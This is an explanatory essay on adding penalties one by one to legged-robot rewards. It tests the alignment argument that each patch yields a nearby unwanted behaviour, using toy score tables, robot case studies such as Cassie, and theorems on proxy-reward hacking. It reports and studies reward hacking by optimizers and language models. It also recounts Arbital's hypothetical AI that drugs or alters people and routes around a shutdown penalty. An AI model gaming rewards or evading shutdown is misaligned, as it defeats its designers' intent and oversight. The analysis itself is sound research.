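# Adding penalties one by one to robot rewards: does each fix produce the next unwanted behavior?

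## Penalty patching and the prediction it tests

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Robotics engineers use it to teach legged robots to walk. They put much of their effort into the scoring formula, because a robot can often score well by moving in a way nobody wanted. A common remedy is to subtract points for the unwanted movement and train again.

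Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued that removing an unwanted behavior with a penalty tends to produce a closely related one. They mostly had in mind machines far more capable than legged robots. But engineers routinely add such penalties when training legged robots, so those robots are a reasonable place to look for evidence.

### How a humanoid learns to walk

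In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single graphics card to train a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. A policy is the learned rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. They trained it in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot's body would move and what it would hit, with thousands of simulated robots running at once. Every ten seconds each robot got a new command for speed and direction, and one time in five the command was to stand still. The simulator also shoved the robots, varied their mass and friction, and put rough ground under them, so that the policy would work on a real robot walking on a real floor.

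The reward is the score. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, give its usual form as a weighted sum:

r = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + c₃r₃ + …

Each r on the right is a term computed from the robot's motion, and each c is a weight the engineer picks. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of r over a whole run.

A penalty term subtracts points from the reward for a measured quantity such as torque, foot slip or body tilt. The G1's reward has fewer than ten terms, while older humanoid rewards often had more than 20. It adds points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, for swinging the feet at about the right height, and for every time step without a fall. It subtracts points when the joints stray far from a default pose, when the feet cross or turn away from parallel, when the torso leans, and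 when one motor command differs sharply from the last.

The weights determine how training trades one behavior against another. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot earns up to 7 points per time step for matching its commanded speed and loses half a point per unit of sliding speed in a foot on the ground. Training will keep a little sliding if it helps the robot match its commanded speed enough to outweigh the penalty.

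Engineers add penalties because a reward for the task alone doesn't specify how the robot should move. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), a reward only for following velocity commands could produce "violent vibrations". Ha and colleagues found no general set of rules for choosing the terms, so engineers choose them by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the routine, in which engineers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behavior, revise the reward and repeat. Here, a round is one such cycle, and a patch is a penalty term that the engineer adds or reweights in response to an unwanted behavior in a trained policy.

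Many fixes are not patches in this sense. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and it separates flawed scoring from a loosely built environment, which is usually fixed by repairing the environment. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the developers of Asimov, a humanoid that oscillated violently on startup, worked mainly on what the policy could observe rather than on penalties. They withheld the exact velocity readings that a real robot doesn't have, and they simulated the delay of a few milliseconds in some joint readings. They also raised the penalty on pelvis rotation from 0.05 to 0.08, because Asimov's narrow stance makes it prone to tipping sideways. A fault caused by bad sensor data could persist however many penalties are added, and could then be mistaken for evidence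 that penalties just move problems around.

Some roboticists have nonetheless complained about patching in terms familiar from alignment writing. Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019) worked with a two-legged robot. In *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, they wrote that adapting an existing policy through small changes and additions to its reward gives "ever-more cumbersome reward functions" and may change the behavior in unexpected ways.

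### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, gives a more specific version of the complaint for AI alignment. Suppose some criterion ranks X as the best thing to do, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything bad about X. The next-best option may then be X′, the behavior most similar to X that does not trigger P.

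The article's main example is an AI with the goal of producing human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers give it more computing power, it can conceive of more options and starts planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty of 100 points for administering heroin. The AI gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing a new one. They manage to define and penalize a category for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine to do the forcing. After another patch it plans to pay humans to do it, and after another, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Once it is too capable for anyone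 to edit, it discovers the option of altering human brains to make their own opiates.

In the article's notation, Uᵢ is the AI's preferences in round i, and Xᵢ is the best attainable result under those preferences, which the humans dislike. The humans add a penalty Pᵢ to get Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles into a new state that seems acceptable. Uᵢ₊₁ leads to a new bad optimum Xᵢ₊₁ only after "the next expansion of the policy space" (the range of behaviors the AI can find). Xᵢ₊₁ resembles Xᵢ and barely escapes Pᵢ.

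So a patch that works does not refute the claim, since every patch in the formal summary works for a while. The story is a little looser than the summary, because the separate machine, the paid humans and the advertising campaign each follow a patch directly, with no stated gain in intelligence. This gives two predictions to test in robots. A substitute behavior may appear at the next training run, or it may appear only after something widens the search.

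Arbital lists three preconditions. One is that when something blocks the search at X, the search can find a similar X′ that satisfies whatever criterion favored X. An agent that picks actions for their consequences does this, and so do other kinds of search.

The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of X. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a program is penalized for playing in the center, its designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically almost equivalent to the center.

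The designers must also lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is rich enough, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep adding patches to tell it which positions are good. The article gives an exception. If an early, weak chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons, forbidding that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

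A commenter under the article accepts its logic but thinks it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looks "totally doomed". People in legged robotics do build such systems, and the robots walk. Either the robots don't meet one of the preconditions for the predicted trouble, or it has yet to appear.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes will fail to resolve it and just regenerate it somewhere else. The article gives two sources of resistance. First, some behaviors, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any goal, so an AI penalized for disabling its off switch might build a second system to carry on its work while it is off. Second, what people want is sometimes too complicated for a simple description to pin down, so each simple description is best satisfied by some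 new odd outcome. Only the second source has much to do with a walking robot. An older version of the page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines the term relative to the current state of the art, so someone can call a problem patch-resistant while believing that a good solution exists and that nobody yet knows how to build it.

### Next-best by score, most similar in behavior

The claim is that the optimizer moves to the behavior with the next-best score, and that this behavior will be the one most similar to the old one. The first part is nearly a definition of optimizing. An earlier wording of the article, also on LessWrong, stresses that the AI does not need a hidden wish for the bad behavior, since the patch removes the top-ranked behavior and the next one takes its place. The second part, about similarity, is an empirical prediction.

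Stuart Armstrong gives a reason for the bet in *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. An AI tries a behavior because it scores well, so the banned behavior probably had a high value, and other behaviors close to it probably score well too. Armstrong's cleaning robot rushes and breaks a white vase. Forbidden to break white vases, it breaks a blue one. (Armstrong would rather have the robot infer the general rule from the list of patches.)

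This reasoning holds only if similar behaviors get fairly similar scores. They do in the vase example, since a vase's color doesn't affect how fast the robot cleans. This is less clear for gaits, because a slightly different foot placement can cause a fall, and the gaits between a good stride and a good hop may all be stumbles. The second-highest-scoring behavior could then be very different from the highest-scoring one.

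A comment under Armstrong's post describes a real case involving Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. In its fleets, damaged front-line ships traded places with ships in the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules to make the trade slower. One of the new loopholes was a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. Both tricks deal with the burden of a damaged ship, so the incentives are clearly related, but whether sinking a ship is similar to moving it to the rear is a subjective judgment.

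In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study from outside robotics, researchers trained a model on a reward that it could exploit in three known ways. When they blocked any two, exploitation concentrated on the remaining one. This is good evidence of substitution but no evidence about distance, because only one known exploit still earned reward.

Testing the similarity part of the prediction requires a measure, because otherwise similarity depends on the judgment of whoever watches the video. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), which looks for exploits in an ice hockey video game, counts two shots of the same type as different strategies if their positions are at least 2 meters apart. Repeated runs of ordinary reinforcement learning found the same two strategies, and the new method found eight more. For a walking robot, the measure might compare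 joint angles or the timing of each foot's contact with the ground.

The starting point of the search matters too. An engineer can continue training the old policy under the new reward or start from scratch. Continued training can lead to quite different behavior, although one would expect it to stay closer to the old behavior than a fresh start would. Xie and colleagues had a policy that stepped in place with a shaky pelvis. They continued training it with a reward for a steady pelvis and a target speed of zero, and the robot learned to stand still. Their new reward replaced the old one outright, so this was a bigger change than a patch, but it is a reason not to assume that a search will find only similar behaviors.

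### How far a walking robot fits the argument

The search condition holds, with the training algorithm doing the search. Ha and colleagues explain that running the finished policy takes one quick pass through a neural network at each control step. The policy therefore doesn't plan around penalties, and any search for substitute behaviors happens only during training.

The richness condition holds to a degree. Asimov's policy sends 12 joint commands at every step, each from a continuous range, so nobody can list all the resulting gaits. The space of possible actions is still small compared with the one in the happiness story, since it includes only leg movements and not actions such as hiring people. Engineers can also shrink the space directly. Seo and colleagues did this by limiting commands based on each joint's range of motion and by ending any simulated run in which the torso touched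 the ground.

A complete specification of good walking would have to cover style, which is harder to measure than speed or falls. *ROOT* (2026), a paper on generating rewards from a user's description, notes that posture and limb coordination are often easier to recognize by eye than to write as reward terms. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies learned on a standard test for simulated humanoids earned more than 75 percent of the available reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped along facing backward or rocked in place scored about as well. The test's reward is a poor proxy reward, meaning a poor written stand-in for what the designer wants.

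But the raters could easily see that something was wrong. Nearly all their naturalness ratings on that set of tasks were zero, and they gave every one with high confidence. A designer who can't write a reward for good walking may still recognize bad walking when they see it, which gives each round a check that the written reward doesn't provide. This check can miss harmful behavior, though, because some of it, such as excessive contact force, is hard to judge from a video. In the same work, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

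Unlike in the happiness story, the robot never becomes too clever to edit. If a patch fails, the engineer usually loses some training time and possibly breaks a gearbox, but can try again.

### Four things a patch can do

Displacement means that a different unwanted behavior serves the same incentive as the old one. For example, a robot might keep up its speed by dragging a foot and then, after a penalty on foot slip is added, by hopping. A new fault alone doesn't show displacement, because it might have been present all along but less noticeable than the first, or it might be due to chance in a particular training run. Testing for displacement would require several runs with and without the penalty, and a record of which terms reward the new behavior. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking the individual terms in any case, because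 each one creates an incentive. If the speed term rewards both the drag and the hop, that is displacement. If the hop is also closer to the drag than other gaits are, on a measure chosen beforehand, the result supports the full nearest-unblocked claim.

Sometimes the penalties outweigh the task reward and the robot does too little. This overcorrection shows up as low penalties together with poor performance on the task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) added a reward for swinging the legs to prevent this in a four-legged robot. Without it, the robot could stay in one place and collect the full reward for smooth motion and feet that don't slip. Standing still may well be the next-best behavior by score, but it is hardly the one most similar to a fast, sloppy gait, so overcorrection counts against the half of the claim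 about similarity.

A reward has settled when further rounds reveal no new unwanted behavior under the designer's tests. *Infer and Adapt* (2023) gives a small example. With a reward learned from demonstrations, the robot Cassie hopped slightly at each step. The researchers added three terms to steady its pelvis and forward motion, and to their surprise the hopping also subsided. They reported no new fault. This looks like the start of settling, though it comes from one robot and one set of tests, and the added terms weren't aimed at the hop.

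Reopening occurs when a settled reward produces unwanted behavior again after the optimizer, robot, task or environment changes. To show it, an engineer has to keep the reward fixed, change one of those things, retrain, and find a fault that the earlier tests would have caught. This comes closest to the general prediction in Arbital's formal summary that whatever designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. A reward that settles on the original robot with the original training budget is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if the patched reward kept producing good walking under stronger optimizers and on unfamiliar ground.

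## How a new penalty changes which behavior wins

The weighted-sum reward splits into the points a behavior earns for the task and the points it loses to penalties. For a behavior b, the score is

score(b) = T(b) − w₁c₁(b) − w₂c₂(b) − …

T(b) is the task return, such as the points for matching the commanded speed over a whole run. Each c is the amount of an unwanted quantity that b produces, such as foot vibration, and each w is its weight. A patch adds a new w·c term or changes an existing w.

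Each penalty subtracts zero or more points, so adding one can't raise any behavior's score. When a new penalty makes a different behavior win, that behavior has usually lost points too, but fewer than the previous winner.

### Five behaviors and three penalties

Take an invented robot with only five possible behaviors.

| Behavior | Task return | Vibration cost | Pitch cost | Drag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
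| Vibrating the feet | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hopping with the body pitched | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dragging a leg | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wanted gait | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standing still | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wanted gait also incurs small penalties, because any real step shakes the foot, tips the body and scuffs the ground a little. The engineer doesn't have this table and sees only the behavior training produces. We assume for now that training always finds the highest score.

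With no penalties, the robot vibrates its feet. The engineer penalizes vibration, then body pitch, then foot drag, each with a weight of 4. The table below shows how the scores change, with all three penalties at a weight of 20 in the last column.

| Behavior | No penalty | Vibration | Vibration and pitch | All three | All three, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating the feet | **10** | 6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | −12 |
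| Hopping | 9.5 | **9.1** | 5.1 | 4.7 | −14.5 |
| Dragging a leg | 9 | 8.6 | **7.8** | 3.8 | −17 |
| Wanted gait | 8 | 7.6 | 7.2 | **6.8** | 2 |
| Standing still | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Once the vibration penalty is added, hopping earns the highest total reward. Adding the pitch penalty shifts the advantage to dragging, and adding the drag penalty shifts it to the wanted gait. The first two penalties only replace one fault with another because the same task return rewards all three faults. An engineer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that patching doesn't work, but would conclude the opposite after a third.

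The substitutes are not especially similar to the behaviors they replace. With the three costs as coordinates, the wanted gait is closest to foot vibration, at a distance of 0.91, while standing is at 1.00 and hopping at 1.28. The optimizer still moves to hopping because it has the next-best score. Three costs describe a gait only crudely, and another measure could put hopping closer, but the optimizer selects for score, whether or not the behaviors are similar.

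At a weight of 20, the wanted gait's small penalties add up to 6 points, and standing still wins with 3 points to the gait's 2. If all three penalties have the same weight, the wanted gait wins only when that weight is above 2.5, where it beats vibrating, and below about 16.7, where it beats standing still. Engineers have ways to discourage standing still.

A heavy penalty weight can also make a further penalty unnecessary. At a weight of 20, the wanted gait wins once the vibration and pitch penalties are in place, scoring 4 points while dragging and standing still each score 3. Dragging tips the body slightly more than the wanted gait does, and at that weight the difference is enough to make dragging lose. If the engineer then adds a drag penalty as a precaution, the robot stands still instead of walking as wanted.

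Penalties also accumulate at lower weights. At a weight of 4, each patch lowers the wanted gait's score by another 0.4 points. If every later patch lowers it by the same amount, standing wins after the thirteenth.

### When patching can stop

Call the wanted gait g and an unwanted behavior u. The wanted gait outscores u when

T(u) − T(g) < w₁[c₁(u) − c₁(g)] + w₂[c₂(u) − c₂(g)] + …

The left side is the extra task return from the unwanted behavior, and the right side is its extra penalty. Designers can stop adding penalties when no reachable unwanted behavior scores higher than the wanted one. A behavior is reachable if the training algorithm could find it on this robot, in this simulator, with this training budget. Standing still counts as unwanted whenever the robot is commanded to walk.

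This condition is much easier to meet than listing every bad behavior. An ugly gait that earns 5 points for the task needs no penalty, because it already loses to a wanted gait that scores 6.8. The penalties only have to address bad behaviors that would otherwise outscore the wanted one. A robot could therefore have a huge number of possible gaits and still need only a few penalties.

Each new penalty lowers the wanted gait's score, which is the score an unwanted behavior has to beat. Suppose the robot can also shuffle, which earns a task return of 7 and incurs none of the three penalties. Without the penalties, the wanted gait wins by 8 to 7. With all three, its score falls to 6.8 and shuffling wins, so the penalties themselves have introduced a new fault. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a related point about language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that each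 component added to guide the learning gives the policy something new to exploit.

Now suppose that a stronger optimizer, or a change to the robot, makes a new gait reachable. This gait slams the knees into their stops. Its task return is 9.5, and its three costs are the same as the wanted gait's. It scores 8.3 and the wanted gait scores 6.8, so an unwanted gait wins again. Reweighting the old penalties can't help, because both gaits lose the same number of points at any weight, which leaves the slamming gait 1.5 points ahead. The engineer has to measure something new, such as the force at the knee.

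In practice nobody can check the stopping condition directly, because that would require a list of every reachable behavior and its score. Each round shows only what one training run found, so rounds without unwanted behavior are stronger evidence that the condition is met when the training explored more thoroughly.

### Why training may miss the top of the ranking

A policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, starts from what the policy already does, tries small random variations, and shifts the policy toward those that earn more reward. Like other learning algorithms, it doesn't choose a behavior by comparing entries in a table.

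So after the vibration patch, training that continues from the vibrating gait might never reach hopping. If every gait between the two is a stumble that scores below 6, training could instead drift to the wanted gait, which scores 7.6, and stay there. The engineer would see good walking after a single patch, even though hopping would score 9.1. Another run with different random numbers might find the hop. Training can also get stuck on an unwanted behavior. A robot that scores 3 points for standing still may never learn to walk if its first clumsy steps score less than that.

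*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among all the policies that earn the full reward, policy gradient converges to the one closest to its starting policy. Closeness here means low KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. Policy gradient learns only from actions that the current policy already takes fairly often, so it reweights old behavior rather than jumping to something distant.

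This gives some support to the similarity half of the nearest-unblocked claim, at least when an engineer continues training the old policy. But the theorem assumes a reward that is either 0 or 1, a finite set of possible outputs, and a convex family of policies, meaning that any blend of two policies in the family is also in it. With a reward of 0 or 1, many policies tie for best, and closeness to the starting policy breaks the tie. A walking reward has many possible values, so there may be only one best policy. Neural network policies don't generally form a convex family either. And if the engineer restarts from a random network, staying close to the starting policy doesn't imply staying close to the old gait.

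Shenfeld and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly on language models but also on a simulated robot arm. After the arm learned to pick up a can, they checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left old skills nearly unchanged, whereas training on supplied examples of the new task tended to erase them. This fits the theorem, but the researchers did not penalize an old behavior to see what replaced it.

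Local search makes a reward look safer than it is, because a high-scoring fault can go unfound for years. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the example of Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulated runner. A better optimizer found a cartwheel that outscored all earlier gaits by so much that it broke the simulator. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four environments and looked for sudden changes in behavior as the models grew larger. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine led to reward hacking. The flaws included setting the wrong weights and measuring quantities over too narrow a range of situations, both of which are easy mistakes to make in a walking reward.

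### What happens to a quantity the reward omits

The knee-slamming gait earns the most reward by sacrificing something the reward doesn't include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an optimizer will always do this.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, L attributes describe the state of the world, and the human wants more of each. A shared constraint limits them, so past some point more of one means less of another. The human gives the robot a proxy reward that mentions only some of the attributes. They prove that if the optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, which would let it raise a mentioned one and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged.

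Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The human's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5, none can go below zero, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The optimizer raises those two to about 7.1 and drops the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

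Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so they prove a stronger theorem about when the loss has no limit. Optimizing the proxy will bring utility to or below any given level, however low, as long as some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the feasible states above any given utility form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs can produce this condition.

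Walking robots fit these assumptions only in part:

- **Tradeoffs.** The model requires that giving up any unmentioned attribute can always buy more of a mentioned one. Harder landings sometimes buy speed, but a smoother gait may also follow commands better.
- **Rewards that keep rising.** The proxy has to keep increasing with each attribute it mentions. A reward for matching a commanded speed stops increasing once the robot matches it.
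- **Complete optimization.** The robot has to get to the best possible proxy score, or keep raising the score without limit. Local search often stops earlier.
- **Room to fall.** The unlimited-loss theorem needs an attribute that can get very bad. Torque limits, and rules that end a run when the robot falls, restrict how far a gait can deteriorate, although a ruined gearbox may lie within those limits.

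So the theorems suggest looking for the next fault in quantities that a robot must give up some speed or stability to protect. They don't imply that everything missing from a walking reward will collapse.

### How closely a proxy has to match

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimizing a proxy reward could lower the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the two are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

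In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's count. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two.

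Unhackability is a much stricter condition than the stopping condition for patches. In the gait example, the wanted gait scores highest after three patches. But foot vibration still scores 5.6 and standing scores 3, although an engineer worried about the gearbox would prefer standing. That one reversed pair makes the reward hackable, even though training ends at the right gait.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are essentially useless for large sets of policies. If the set contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to it (an open set), then any two unhackable rewards rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, they improve in different directions, so some small change to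 the policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies with near-optimal proxy scores doesn't avoid the problem, because that set also contains small changes in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, the result reverses. There is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking, provided the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition, which the original theorem left out. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a proxy that isn't constant can only match the true ranking or reverse it. The proof starts from the true reward and changes it gradually until two policies tie, so the resulting proxy may differ from the true reward only by treating two policies as equal.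 The proof shows that unhackable proxies exist but gives an engineer little help in writing one.

These theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Robots have continuous joint angles and motor commands, so the proofs don't apply directly, but the geometry still suggests which case is closer. Limiting the joint commands shrinks the region of possible policies but still leaves room for small changes in every direction. An engineer who picks among a dozen saved policies has a finite set, although the training that produced them searched the larger region.

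Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", noting that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser standard. It starts from a base policy for which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts hacking only when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. For a patched robot, the natural base is the policy from the previous round. If the engineer likes a new hop better than the old vibration, the hop would not count as hacking, even though it needs fixing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this looser definition to prove a guarantee for corrections learned from human feedback.

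Even a perfect reward can rank gaits wrongly if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of the world exploitable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. On a finite set of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy reward do not guarantee an unexploitable model. A gait might win only because the simulator overestimates the friction under the feet. If the engineer penalized that gait, similar gaits would still score too well because the friction would still be wrong. Errors in the model matter less over short periods, and the paper derives a time horizon within which any reversal in ranking stays below a chosen size.

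### Specifying everything in advance

Designers can patch each fault after it appears, or they can try to write a reward that rules out all the faults beforehand. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate the minimum information needed for the second approach. They agree that designers can typically patch any particular failure once someone has identified it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

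Their lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe reward must contain is the product of two factors. The first grows as the performance the designer requires rises above what an optimizer with an arbitrary goal would deliver. The second is 1 divided by the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome, because the designer has to specify backup options in case the preferred ones are unavailable. Suppose the required performance is 0.5 on their scale, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, and the agent can achieve a given outcome one time in a million. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits and the second is a million, so a safe reward needs at least 2.3 million bits.

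The bound depends on assumptions that mostly don't hold for a walking robot. It treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about the next. But an engineer who dislikes one kind of foot slip will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version with groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the number of backup options could still be enormous. Both versions, however, assume an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. They also assume that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns anything about the environment, whereas patching changes the reward after the agent has learned.

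Their conclusion changes when optimization is limited. They prove that for any budget of information, however small, some proxy improves on the best policy available without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. The proof assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy only weakly and that those uninformed policies aren't all equally good. In the gait example, the engineer gets a better result from a search too weak to find the knee slam than from one that finds it. They do not establish when continually updating the reward would avoid catastrophe.

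### Revising the reward between rounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove theorems about updating the proxy, which are more encouraging than their results on fixed proxies. In this version of the model, the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off.

If nothing limits the robot's behavior, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it could destroy a huge amount of an attribute left out of its reward for a tiny gain in one that is included. The analysis therefore assumes that the robot is efficient, giving up an omitted attribute only when its gains require it, and that each attribute has steady or diminishing returns. The human then builds each proxy reward from the attributes that matter most at that moment, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of the shared constraint. Near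 the current state, any increase in this proxy is also a real improvement. If the robot moves slowly enough to stay near that state until the next update, every round helps, until the attributes at the cutoff for inclusion matter equally.

In the recommender example, the attributes that matter most are the ones that have fallen lowest. The human checks which attributes have fallen and includes them in the next proxy. An engineer does something similar when they add a drag penalty after a robot starts dragging its feet.

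The model differs from robot reward design in important ways. It limits how many attributes the proxy can include at once, so old ones drop out, whereas penalties added to a robot's reward usually stay and keep lowering the wanted gait's reward. The human in the model knows exactly how much each attribute matters, while an engineer has to guess the weights. A robot can also violate the model's efficiency assumption with a twitch that earns nothing. Training can leave the safe neighborhood in a single round, especially after a fresh start. But an engineer can discard a bad simulated policy, whereas damage in the model carries over from one round to the next.

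Adding penalties one by one can be guaranteed to end when the designer has already defined success. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a designer who knows the target policy gives the worst action the lowest possible reward. The learner shifts to the other actions, and the designer then penalizes the next worst. Only the target is left after at most as many steps as there are actions. This guarantee requires a finite list of actions, a known target and penalties that don't lower the target's reward, but real penalties do lower the reward for the wanted gait.

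Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, handle tasks that a designer can write as a logical formula. In one, a simulated robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. A reward for progress gives 0.39 to a policy that quickly takes the blue flag but never reaches the orange, and only 0.34 to one that collects both, because the reward discounts later points. The obvious fix is to add a penalty for time spent without progress, but then the policy that finishes the task scores −1.33, while one that heads straight for the forbidden yellow flag scores −0.69 because touching it ends the run and stops the penalties. Making the penalty heavier doesn't change which policy wins in this example.

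They check how often the robot completes the task and, if it fails too often, increase the points for getting past the stage where it stalls. They show that a finite number of these updates leads to the best progress the environment allows. This is possible because the formula states exactly when the task is done and has a finite number of stages, but nobody has a comparable formula for a natural-looking walk.

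In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching on a language model, in a setting with far more ways to cheat. They trained the model to score well under simulated regulations, including real ones with their historical patches removed. Whenever the model found a successful loophole, the system wrote a new rule against it, gave zero reward to any plan that broke the rule, and continued training. They report that this "does not converge to stability", as the new rules push the search toward subtler loopholes. However, the set-up favors that outcome because it gives a bonus for beating the best score so far, which keeps rewarding the search for something better. A walking reward gives the same amount for a good stride every time, so an acceptable gait can remain the highest-scoring behavior.

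*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports how often a patch fails. The researchers repaired rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a language model's answers, and had an adversary attack each repaired rubric again. In 247 of 293 cases (84 percent), the adversary found a new exploit after the first repair, and a second round patched it. The repairs still raised the share of tasks on which the honest answer outscored the exploit from 0.1 to 33 percent. Ordinary robot training has no adversary attacking each patch, so 84 percent is probably an overestimate for robots learning to walk. Most of the repairs were also not penalties, since only 276 of the 1,451 criteria the system added were negative.

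## Sequences of fixes that engineers have recorded

Testing these predictions on real designers requires a record of what the robot did wrong in each round, what the engineer changed, and what the robot did next. Few such records exist. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on teaching a robot with wheels on telescoping legs to stand up, says that a lot of trial and error probably lies behind the field's successes and notes that papers often leave it out.

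The usable accounts cover one real walking robot, several kinds of simulated creature, a racing game and a wargame. Some designers changed a measurement or banned a tactic instead of adding a penalty, but these cases still show what an optimizer does once someone blocks the behavior it had found.

### Cassie's shaking pelvis

The fullest account of a real walking robot comes from Xie and colleagues. Their robot, Cassie, is about a meter tall and weighs 31 kilograms, most of it in the pelvis. They first rewarded it for copying reference motions, such as stepping in place, recorded from an older hand-tuned controller. Cassie learned to step in place, but its pelvis shook, both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated robot could still do its task, but on the real one the shaking caused excessive wear, which the reward didn't measure.

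They then wrote a new reward:

r = 0.5 exp(−‖ω‖²) + 0.5 rᵥ

Here ω is the angular velocity of the pelvis, and rᵥ rewards the robot for matching a target velocity. The first term is at its maximum of 0.5 when the pelvis doesn't rotate, and it shrinks toward zero as the pelvis rotates faster. When Xie and colleagues continued training the old policy with this reward and a target speed of zero, Cassie learned to stand still. They call the result "a perfectly usable policy for this particular reward", and they are right, because a motionless robot has a steady pelvis and a speed of exactly zero, so no stepping gait can score higher.

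This failure is best described as an omitted requirement, because the researchers wanted Cassie to step and the new reward didn't include stepping. It resembles displacement, with one fault replacing another, but the incentive behind the shaky stepping was the reward for copying a stepping motion, and that reward was gone. Overcorrection is a closer match, since the robot did too little, but there was no longer a reward for stepping that a penalty could outweigh.

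The designer's next step depends on whether standing still is displacement or the result of an omitted requirement. If it were displacement, the obvious response would be to penalize it and wait for the next substitute. When a requirement has been omitted, the designer has to put it back.

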